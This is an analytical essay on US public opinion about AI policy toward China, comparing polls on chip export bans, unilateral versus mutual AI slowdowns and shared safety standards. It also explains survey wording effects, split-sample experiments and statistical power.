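American Compass's finding that 58% of respondents want a complete ban on selling AI chips to China is fairly convincing because YouGov asked them twice. It first asked whether to sell the chips or prohibit the sales, with an argument for each. It then described a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best ones, and asked again. The 58% chose prohibition both times. Another 33% ended up choosing the compromise, and 9% would sell the most advanced chips. The results have no "not sure" category, though, so some of the 58% may not have had a firm view. American Compass calls its respondents "Americans", but YouGov matched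 the sample to registered voters.

Younger respondents were more open to sales. Only 39% of those born from 1997 onwards wanted a complete ban, against 69% of those born between 1946 and 1964. The younger group had just 122 people, so its margin of error is at least ±9 points, but the age pattern is the same as in YouGov's question about research.

Respondents were also more willing to trade with China in general than to sell it chips. When American Compass asked what Trump should do at his meeting with Xi the following week, 66% wanted him to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation, 12% wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies, and 22% were not sure. The Chicago Council found that 72% of respondents and 70% of Republicans favoured a deal that would lower tariffs on Chinese goods in return for larger Chinese purchases of American farm products.

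### Wanting limits while refusing to share

A person can consistently support shared limits on AI and oppose chip sales to China. China gains a capability when an American company sells it chips or shares research with it, whereas shared limits require both China and the United States to give one up. Someone whose main aim is to keep very powerful AI out of the Chinese government's hands could sensibly favour both policies. The United States combined similar policies in the Cold War, when it signed the 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union while restricting sales of advanced technology to it.

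Some people support both shared standards and export controls. When the AI Policy Institute asked the same respondents about both, 55% supported shared standards and 64% supported export controls. These add up to 119%, so at least 19% supported both. Only 16% opposed export controls, so most supporters of shared standards either favoured the controls or were unsure about them. But these supporters may have been picturing an agreement among allies, with export controls as another way of keeping China out, so their answers don't show whether they would support a deal with Beijing.

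American Compass tested this more directly, though on trade. It classed 39% of its respondents as strong "China Hawks" because they called China a rival or an adversary, opposed Chinese investment and opposed chip exports. Of these, 55% still wanted Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation, and 24% wanted a hard line. So about 21% of the whole sample took the hawkish side on all three questions and also wanted a deal. This shows that people can oppose selling a technology to China and still support some agreements with it.

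People on both sides can misuse these figures. An opponent of an AI agreement might cite the 53% who told YouGov that companies should not share research as evidence that "most Americans reject AI cooperation with China," while a supporter might cite the 66% from American Compass as evidence that "two thirds of Americans want a deal with China." Both percentages are accurate, but neither comes from a question about limiting AI. Someone could even use the American Compass survey alone to argue either that Americans want to cut China off, citing the 58% who would ban all chip sales, or that they want to work with it, citing the 66%. Readers can catch the error quickly by checking what each country would gain or give up under the policy in the question.

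People's reasons for withholding technology could make them either more or less open to an agreement. American Compass asked those who wanted to ban most or all chip exports which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime, and 17% chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. People who fear the technology itself have a reason to want limits on it everywhere, whereas people who want the biggest lead would have to give up that goal to accept limits. But the more popular argument is also about the Chinese government. In the same survey, 70% agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so that helping one can help the other. Anyone who believes that will probably want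 proof that a Chinese company is keeping its promise to stay within a limit.

Limits and export controls could also conflict in practice. Inspectors might need to share monitoring technology with China to verify an agreement, and safety researchers might need to reveal how they test American models. Chinese negotiators could ask for easier access to chips in return for accepting limits. The Trump administration has already decided to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to customers in China, according to the Chicago Council, although Chinese restrictions had blocked those sales as of May 2026. If the two policies conflicted, voters who support both shared limits and a chip ban would have to decide which mattered more, and none of these polls measures that choice.

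## Separate slowing down alone from slowing down together

In a unilateral slowdown, the United States slows its AI development whatever China does, while in a mutual slowdown both countries slow down under an agreement. Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about something close to a unilateral slowdown, and readers can easily mistake the large majorities in favor for support for a mutual one.

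Pollsters usually ask people to choose between rules for American AI companies and either faster development or keeping the lead over China. They ask this because politicians argue about it. According to Change Research, President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", have all argued that regulation could make America lose its technological lead. The question measures whether voters would accept that loss without a promise from China to slow down too.

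Pollsters who ask only about slowing down alone can underestimate or overestimate support for slowing down together. An American who fears AI, and fears a Chinese lead even more, would rather race than slow down alone but would prefer slowing down together to either. These pollsters would count her as an opponent. Another American might want strict rules because he distrusts technology companies, yet refuse any deal with Beijing, and they would count him as a supporter.

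"Slowing down together" can refer to companies or to countries. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Unless China joined, this would still be a unilateral slowdown by the United States.

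### Questions in which the only cost is speed

The largest majorities come from questions that mention slower development as the only drawback. Gallup asked one such question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that works on American technological competitiveness. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted AI capabilities as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

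The wording made the rules easy to choose, because "maintaining" them suggests that they already exist and that choosing speed meant giving up a protection. The question also combined safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen medical records could give the same answer as someone worried about losing control of a very capable system. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

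The trade-off also did not mention China or the risk of falling behind. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted the rules, at least 59% of adults must have wanted both the rules and the lead. Many of them may think the country can slow down a little and still be first, in which case they have not accepted a Chinese lead.

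Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an even larger majority. In September, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which gives people a reason unrelated to China to want independent standards. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describes a Fox News poll in which most registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

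Support for stopping AI development depends a good deal on whether people can choose "slow down" instead. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Politico's September poll of more than 2,000 adults apparently had no such middle option, and 48% agreed that companies should pause development. Landymore reports that 58% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause, while 28% wanted to continue because of AI's benefits. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Some of the 48% who supported a pause would probably have accepted a slowdown instead.

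The Associated Press and NORC asked a simpler question that mentioned no tradeoff. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. The poll used a probability panel of 2,140 people, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points, so it is good evidence that most Americans are uneasy about the pace. But people who dislike the pace may still think the country has no choice but to keep it up.

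### Questions that put the lead at risk

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Most voters therefore chose caution even though the question gave competition with China as the reason for speed. But going by Balara's description of the question, voters were not told that the United States would lose its lead by being careful.

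TIME reports a similar result from an older AI Policy Institute poll. In June 2024, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter thinking mainly of China could have chosen it because it seemed tougher on China.

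The institute's other trade-off question came closer to a mutual slowdown. Half of voters said the United States should use its advantage in AI to prevent *any* country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and demanding tests. Another 23% wanted to build as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The limits favored by the 50% would bind China too, but America would impose them from a position of strength. Some of these voters might have been just as happy to negotiate, while others would have seen negotiation as giving up the advantage. The poll is also more than two years old.

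At around the same time, a poll sponsored by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found that a plurality of Americans saw the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI as a greater risk than rapid AI development in the United States. This doesn't really contradict the institute's poll, because people can fear a Chinese lead more than fast American development and still want American companies to be careful. The group itself notes that only a minority supported rapid development.

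Two polls from the spring of 2026 described the loss more directly. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) draws on an online survey of 1,000 registered voters in March. The survey asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure. The ten-point gap has a margin of error of about ±5.4 points before accounting for any design effect, so it is probably real. Surprisingly, Republicans were no keener on limited regulation than Democrats, with 48% calling it the bigger risk compared with 42% of Democrats.

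In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead in AI. A majority preferred the rules even if that potentially ceded the lead to China, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The firm's public summary gives no percentages for this question, so the size of the majority is unknown. A year earlier, the firm asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that made American companies "less competitive globally", and a majority in every party supported them. Republicans may have been more reluctant in 2026 because the question named China, but a Republican president had also spent another year arguing against regulation.

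People who fear AI, even as an extinction risk, are not necessarily willing to slow down alone. In Politico's September poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, according to Goddard. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

### Why the results differ so much

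The table puts the trade-off questions side by side, starting with the mildest loss.

| Poll | Who answered | What caution might cost | Is China named? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Adults | Slower development | No | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Slower development | No | 86% for standards, 9% against |
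| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | Voters | Not being the first country | No | 75% in each party careful |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Registered voters | Rapid progress that keeps America ahead | Yes | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Registered voters | China may become world leader | Yes | 43% fear light rules more, 33% strict rules, 23% not sure |
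| Change Research, April 2026 | Registered voters | The lead may go to China | Yes | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Adults | Falling behind | Unclear | Split |

Support for caution seems to depend most on the size of the loss described in the question. It is around 80% when caution means delay, and much closer to half when it means losing the lead. Naming China matters less than one might expect, judging by the Fox News poll, in which voters heard about China and still chose caution. People seem to react more strongly to the prospect of China winning than to a mention of China as a competitor.

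The answer options explain another part of the spread. Almost a quarter of Napolitan's respondents said they were not sure, while almost nobody is undecided in the Fox News figures. If unsure respondents are excluded, Napolitan's result becomes 57% to 43%. That would fit the majority in the Change Research poll, which made people choose, so those two polls may agree more than their headline figures suggest. But 57% is still far below 80%, so the "not sure" option cannot explain the whole gap.

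These comparisons are rough because the polls differ in several ways. For example, Napolitan asked which risk was bigger. Someone could think a Chinese lead is the smaller risk and still vote against any rule that made it more likely. Only an experiment that changed one feature at a time could show how much each matters.

The bottom three rows are the relevant ones for claims about China. They suggest that roughly half of Americans would accept safety rules even if it meant losing the lead. The 80% and 86% figures measure willingness to wait longer for better AI, which is easier to accept.

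### How much Americans want to lead

People will give up the lead more readily if they don't value it much, but the published figures on how much Americans value it seem to conflict. RAND concluded from a survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025 that the public sees AI as a race America must win. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% gave American leadership in AI a 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* suggests much less enthusiasm. In June 2026, 43% of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too or not at all important.

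Most of this conflict disappears when the surveys' answers are grouped the same way. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" group to its 43% gives 77%, which is close to RAND's 72% and Gallup's 79%. About three quarters of Americans attach some importance to leading, and fewer than half attach great importance to it. The surveys differ more at the top of the scale, where 22% chose "extremely important" in Pew's detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026) and 37% chose RAND's highest score. That score meant "critical to U.S. national interest", which may have attracted people who care more about national security than about AI.

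Republicans and older people care most about leading in AI. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The age gap was wider: 56% of people 65 and over said this, compared with 26% of those under 30. Younger adults are also more worried about AI's speed than people over 60, according to the Associated Press story *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026). Young Democrats are probably the most likely to support a mutual slowdown.

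That story describes the same September poll as Labow, so the two should not count as separate evidence. When people rated goals for the government's approach to AI, they rated protecting workers about as highly as keeping AI under human control, and both far above competing with China. Limiting environmental harm, growing the economy and promoting innovation fell in between. Democrats and Republicans rated human control and worker protection about equally, but Republicans rated competition higher than Democrats did.

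People rated competing with China as a less important goal than controlling the technology, which makes it harder for opponents of an agreement to claim that the public puts the race first. But because people rated each goal separately, the low rank of competing with China doesn't mean they are willing to lose to it.

### From slowing alone to slowing together

Supporters of an agreement can reasonably argue from these polls that people who would support the United States slowing down alone should also welcome a mutual slowdown. These people already accept slower American AI and a greater risk that China pulls ahead. A mutual slowdown would have the same benefits at home, reduce the risk of falling behind, and slow down Chinese systems that could cause a catastrophe of their own.

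The argument is easier to test with a little algebra. Score the present race as zero, and let *a* be the value a person puts on slowing down alone, *b* the value of a slowdown that China also keeps to, *p* the chance that China keeps to it, and *c* the cost of the agreement itself, such as letting in foreign inspectors. If Chinese cheating simply leaves the United States slowing down alone, then:

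value of the agreement = *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *a* − *c*

She should support the agreement if the result is above zero. Suppose she would slow down alone, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, and gives China a 20% chance of complying. The agreement is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, minus *c*. If *c* is below 0.4, she should prefer the agreement to slowing down alone even though she expects China to cheat, because cheating would leave her side slowing down alone, which she already supports.

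Trust matters far more for a person who refuses to slow down alone. With *a* = −2, *b* = 3 and no other drawbacks, the agreement is worth 5*p* − 2 to her, so she should support it only if she thinks China is more than 40% likely to comply. If the agreement itself has a drawback that subtracts 1 from its value, the threshold rises to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who oppose a unilateral slowdown could still come to support a mutual one, and why verification would matter most to them.

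The argument depends on *b* being larger than *a*, meaning people see a Chinese slowdown as a gain. There is some evidence of this in Change Research's March 2025 survey, which found majority support, across party lines, for slowing China's AI development. Voters may have had export controls in mind, but an agreement that China kept would serve the same goal.

It is much less certain that *a* is positive for the large majorities in the polls. Most people who told Gallup they would keep safety rules also wanted America to stay ahead, and they did not have to choose between the two. Many respondents may also want rules for reasons that an agreement with China would not address, such as protecting jobs or restraining companies they distrust. Some people do reject the race outright. Fortune reports that Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press she could not understand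 the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". The argument works well for someone like her, but judging by the Napolitan, Change Research and Politico polls, it applies to perhaps half the public.

Distrust of China could weaken the argument even for that half. The formula assumes that being cheated is no worse than slowing down alone, which may be wrong. If the United States slowed down alone, it could watch China's progress and speed up again at any time. Under an agreement, it might not notice Chinese cheating until too late, or might feel bound to keep its word while officials argued over the evidence. Many Americans would probably worry about this, since only 17% had confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs in Pew's 2026 survey. None of these trade-off polls measured whether respondents expected China to comply or whether inspections would reassure them.

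Some people may dislike treaties whoever the partner is (a high *c* in the formula), because they don't want other governments to have a say over American companies. The evidence for this is mixed. Shared standards with other countries were the least popular of the eight policies in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, but 74% of Americans favoured a treaty against autonomous weapons in the CISSM survey. Vigers and Lall report that when Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42% wanted to work with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies, and only 14% alone. Even among Republicans, just 19% chose to work alone. That makes a general dislike of cooperation look uncommon, though Gallup was asking about building AI with friendly countries, which is much more appealing than accepting limits alongside a rival.

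The wish to lead is the hardest objection to assess, because people want to lead for different reasons. RAND asked separately how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 38% gave a 10 out of 10, almost the same share as gave American leadership a 10. People more familiar with AI put more weight on American leadership, even after RAND allowed for age, sex and education, but they were about as worried as everyone else about a Chinese lead. RAND interprets this to mean that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, and that they fear a Chinese lead because of how they see China more broadly.

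A mutual slowdown would suit people whose main fear is a Chinese lead, provided they believed China would keep to it. It would do much less for people who want AI's opportunities, since those would arrive later whether or not China slowed down too. Some people who are gloomy about AI in general share this interest in its opportunities. In an April 2026 Fox News survey, competitiveness with other countries was the only area in which more voters thought AI helped (38%) than hurt (32%). An agreement that kept both countries at their current positions would appeal least to people who think China is already ahead, and they outnumber those who think America is ahead.

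## Test how far wording and arguments move the answers

The trade-off polls differ in too many ways to show how much wording alone affects people's answers. The same is true of two questions from spring 2026. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reported that in May, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI rules and 49% wanted it to act independently. In June, the AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of shared safety standards with other countries and 26% opposed. Almost nobody was undecided in the Fox News poll, while 19% were in the institute's. Excluding undecided respondents raises support in the institute's poll to 68% and widens the gap between the two polls from 4 points to 17.

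The parties were also further apart in the Fox News poll. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone, whereas in the institute's poll the parties differed by only six points in their support for shared standards. Fox News offered independence, which many Republicans like, as the alternative to coordination. The institute's respondents read an argument for each side before answering. The samples also differed, and the published percentages can't show which of these differences mattered.

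However, both polls found more support among the oldest respondents than the youngest. In the Fox News poll, support was 54% among voters aged 65 and over and 49% among those under 30. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show 61% among the oldest group and 44% among those aged 18 to 34. Younger Americans care less about leading in AI, but this apparently hasn't made them more supportive of international rules.

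### What random assignment can show

A split-sample experiment avoids the problem. A computer randomly gives each respondent one of two wordings, so the two groups are alike on average in party, age and every other trait, measured or not. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. This works even in an opt-in panel, although the effect might be larger or smaller among people who never join one.

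The margin of error on the difference between two groups is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

With 500 people per wording and answers near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two wordings is 6.2 points, so a smaller difference could easily be chance. Weighting widens that margin. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 adults, interviewed in two batches of about 660. The margin on a difference between the batches is 5.4 points before accounting for the design effect and 7.0 after. If the AI Policy Institute split its June sample in half, a difference would have to reach about 8.4 points to clear the margin.

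Researchers planning an experiment need more people than these thresholds suggest. If the true effect is exactly 6.2 points, luck will make it look smaller about half the time. They therefore usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group, to detect the difference between 60% and 55%. With 500 per group, researchers would detect that difference only about 36% of the time. When a small experiment finds "no effect", an effect of a few points is still quite possible, and that can decide whether a policy has majority support.

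### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the most direct experiment on how arguments affect American views of AI cooperation with China. In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for them. Everyone read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others also read one of three texts:

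- **Nationalism (505 people):** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more so that American AI stays ahead of China's. A leaked official memo compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- **War risks (493 people):** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't fully understand or control, leading to catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
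- **Common humanity (492 people):** This text has the same warning about accidents, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that people could also use it for the good of the world.

All four groups then judged two statements in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages. The examples of cooperation in the second statement were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

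Zhang and Dafoe scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows the share who agreed and the change in average score compared with the control group. The score changes were calculated from the published answers, with "don't know" counted as the overall average, as Zhang and Dafoe did. Each change has a margin of error of about ±0.14.

| Text | Agree: invest more | Change in score | Agree: cooperate | Change in score |
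|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | – | 49% | – |
| Nationalism | 48% | −0.08 | 46% | −0.09 |
| War risks | 46% | −0.17 | 50% | +0.05 |
| Common humanity | 50% | −0.01 | 51% | +0.04 |

Only one of the six changes is larger than its margin of error. People who read about war risks were less supportive of investing in military AI. Zhang and Dafoe report this as a 27% decrease, which is the relative fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45, and not a drop in percentage points. The share who agreed fell by three points, which could easily be chance, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

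Even that effect may be due to chance. With six independent comparisons and no real effects, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one passing the usual 0.05 threshold. The strict Bonferroni correction would require a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the text had no effect) below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The p-value calculated from the published answers is about 0.015, which misses that threshold. The common-humanity group read the same warning about accidents and showed no such fall. That difference may be due to Musk's mention of a world war or to chance.

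None of the texts clearly changed support for cooperation. In the control group, 49% agreed, 16% disagreed, 22% were neutral and 14% didn't know. The results make large changes unlikely, but the groups were too small to rule out a change of four or five points. The experiment also can't show how first hearing about an arms race affects support, because the control group had read about one too.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, concludes that the messages had little effect, apart from the one about war risks. It suggests trying opinion articles or videos that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely. Most respondents apparently saw little conflict between America cooperating with China and building more military AI, since the correlation between their answers on the two was only −0.05. A short text is also a weak test of persuasion,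 and balanced discussion or a trusted leader's endorsement might persuade more people.

The same survey randomly assigned half of its American respondents to rate US AI research and the other half to rate China's. In the group asked about China, 53% called its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% in the group asked about the United States. Many people may already have thought that China was at least level with the United States, which could be one reason why the nationalism text had so little effect.

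### A warning about Chinese leadership

America's New Majority Project found a much larger change. At first, 66% of its respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The pollsters then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for limits fell to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%.

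A 16-point fall among the same people is probably too large to be sampling error, but the survey did not split its sample, so no comparison group answered twice without hearing about China. Some people may change their answer simply because they are asked again, while others may repeat it to look consistent. The wording also seems to have changed. The second version was about enabling *Americans* to develop AI quickly, which sounds more patriotic. Respondents also heard a reason to speed up without a matching reminder of the dangers.

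The warning probably moved some people, but the size of the effect is uncertain. RAND found that people who know little about AI worry about Chinese leadership as much as those who know more, so the argument could plausibly reach a wide audience. But half of respondents still wanted limits after hearing the warning.

The warning is mainly an argument against slowing down alone, so people who changed their minds might still accept a mutual slowdown if they believed China would comply. But in the same poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, with distrust at 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal.

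America's New Majority Project's summary lists the trust question before the repeated question about American limits. If the questionnaire used the same order, people had just been thinking about Chinese cheating when they answered the repeated question, which would have made the warning more persuasive.

Since 74% distrusted the party and 50% favoured limits, at least 24% must have done both. This group would probably support an agreement. The poll can't show how much inspections would sway the others, but someone who doesn't trust the party to comply might still accept an agreement that made cheating easy to detect.

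### Eight questions about eight policies

The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight of AI in its June 2026 poll ranged from 59% to 78% "depending on how the question is framed". The institute says in its methodology note that it used split-sample experiments to test several framings, but its detailed tables list 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for each of the eight questions. Practically the whole sample therefore answered all eight, and the institute did not randomly assign people to these framings.

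The questions were also about different policies:

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
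| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The 19-point range therefore combines the effects of the policy, the alternative and the arguments. In the question with 78% support, respondents chose between mandatory standards and no regulation, and read no argument against the standards. Before the question with 59% support, they read that testing could slow American development and give the government too much influence over companies. Question order may also have mattered. In the published questionnaire, the question with 59% support is the first about AI policy, and the one with 78% support comes fifteen questions later, after several that mention bioweapons or losing control of AI.

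The poll is good evidence that these voters supported many kinds of oversight, but poor evidence of how far wording can move support for any one policy. A different wording might produce a figure below 59%.

The institute came closer to isolating one feature when it asked twice about a temporary ban on more powerful AI, describing the ban in almost identical words but changing the alternative. Sixty-three percent of voters chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safeguards. At least 42% must have chosen the ban the first time and something else the second. Those voters may have been consistent, since someone who prefers safeguards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would answer that way.

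A pollster could produce a similar swing in support for an agreement with China by changing the alternative. If the only other option were an unrestricted race, many people might choose the agreement. If they could instead choose strict American rules combined with export controls, some would probably prefer that. Both results could be accurate, but only the second would show whether people prefer an agreement to the most likely alternatives.

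The sponsor also decides which results readers see first. The AI Policy Institute says in its web summary that oversight won "by at least five to two" in all eight framings. Those eight exclude shared standards with other countries, which won by 55% to 26%, or only about two to one. Including them would widen the range to 55–78% and make the claim false. The omission is defensible because the summary is about *federal* oversight, but a reader who used the headline range to judge support for international cooperation would overestimate it.

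### Adding "international" to a proposal

Researchers can also vary several features of a policy at once. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had a randomly chosen aim (innovation or safety), authority (government or companies) and level (national or international). If a feature makes no difference, people should choose proposals that include it half the time.

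Across all seven countries, people chose safety-focused proposals 12 points more often than innovation-focused ones, but international proposals only about three points more often than national ones. Americans clearly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

Calling a rule international therefore seems to have little effect on Americans' average support for it. This fits the nearly even split in the Fox News poll. It also suggests that the opponents' argument about foreign influence and China may partly explain the low support for shared standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll, though only an experiment with and without that argument could confirm this. Opposing reactions could also produce a small average effect, and the Fox News results suggest that those of Democrats and Republicans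 might partly cancel out.

Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals named no partner countries, so Americans may have pictured allies, the United Nations or nobody in particular. When responses were pooled across the seven countries, the preference for international regulation was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. An agreement about weapons might therefore win public support more easily than one about commercial models, although that pattern may not hold for Americans considering China.

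*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw AI as riskier were *more* supportive of its military uses. This is only a correlation, and people who see the world as dangerous might both fear AI and want a stronger military. Zhang and Dafoe's randomised warning about war had the opposite effect, if any. Campaigners still shouldn't assume that frightening people about AI will make them want an agreement.

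Some experiments are too small to show whether wording or arguments change people's answers. The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a test of 42 volunteers from one online channel. About half imagined being president during a crisis over a Chinese AI breakthrough before estimating the chances of US–China cooperation. With 21 people per group, even a 30-point difference on a yes-or-no question could be due to chance.

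### Reciprocity and verification

The most useful experiment would vary whether China accepts the same limits and whether inspectors can verify compliance. None of these AI surveys did that, so the closest evidence comes from research on other topics.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied public opinion in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on other countries' cuts. People were more willing to punish polluting countries by other means, such as economic sanctions, especially when those countries were breaking a treaty.

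This result probably carries over poorly to AI, but if it did hold, a Chinese promise to slow down would change fewer American minds than one might expect. Burning less coal does not usually give a country's rival a military advantage, whereas many Americans fear that slowing AI would. A 2018 Brookings survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite found that support for using AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it, so at least some people's views depend on what a rival does. The finding about treaty-breakers seems more likely to apply to AI, because people who want to punish cheating on emissions would plausibly want to punish cheating on AI too. Supporters of an agreement could test whether a promise of automatic sanctions makes it more popular.

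Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments in the United States and China on the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to the other. They found signs of this thinking among both publics, and that encouraging people to consider the other side's perspective could backfire. This research is closer to the AI case because it involves the same two countries and their security, but it did not test support for an agreement. The possible backfire is a reason to test messages such as "China fears our AI as much as we fear theirs" before relying on them.

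Neither study shows whether inspections would overcome distrust of Beijing. A pollster could find out by describing the same AI agreement to two random groups and telling only one of them that international inspectors would visit data centres in both countries. Detecting a rise in support from 55% to 60% would take about 3,060 people, or roughly 5,100 with a design effect like the Annenberg survey's. Before allowing for weighting, an ordinary poll of 1,000 would detect a true difference of about nine points 80% of the time.

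## Check what respondents know

Someone who changes her answer when a pollster adds an argument may have been persuaded, or she may have had no opinion before the question. A non-attitude is an answer that someone without a prior opinion makes up on the spot. Questions about AI agreements with China probably produce many non-attitudes, because the agreements are mostly hypothetical and few people follow AI policy or Chinese politics closely.

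### Answers from people without opinions

The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, whose *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, and Converse suspected that a minority had firm views while everyone else answered as if at random.

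He tested this on the people who had switched sides between 1956 and 1958. Their 1958 answers should have helped to predict their 1960 answers if something had persuaded them, but not if they were guessing. On the power and housing question, the two sets of answers were unrelated. His other questions fitted the pattern less well, so power and housing is an extreme case. Later researchers, including Christopher Achen, argued that vague questions caused much of the switching.

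Pure guessing would actually make a majority look smaller. If a fraction *r* of respondents guess evenly between two answers, then:

measured support = *r* × 50% + (1 − *r*) × support among people with opinions

If 40% of respondents guess, splitting evenly between yes and no, and 70% of the rest favour an agreement, the poll will show 62% support (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70). But people without opinions may lean towards whichever answer sounds safer or more agreeable. If three quarters of the guessers say yes, the poll will show 54% support even when only 40% of the other respondents favour an agreement.

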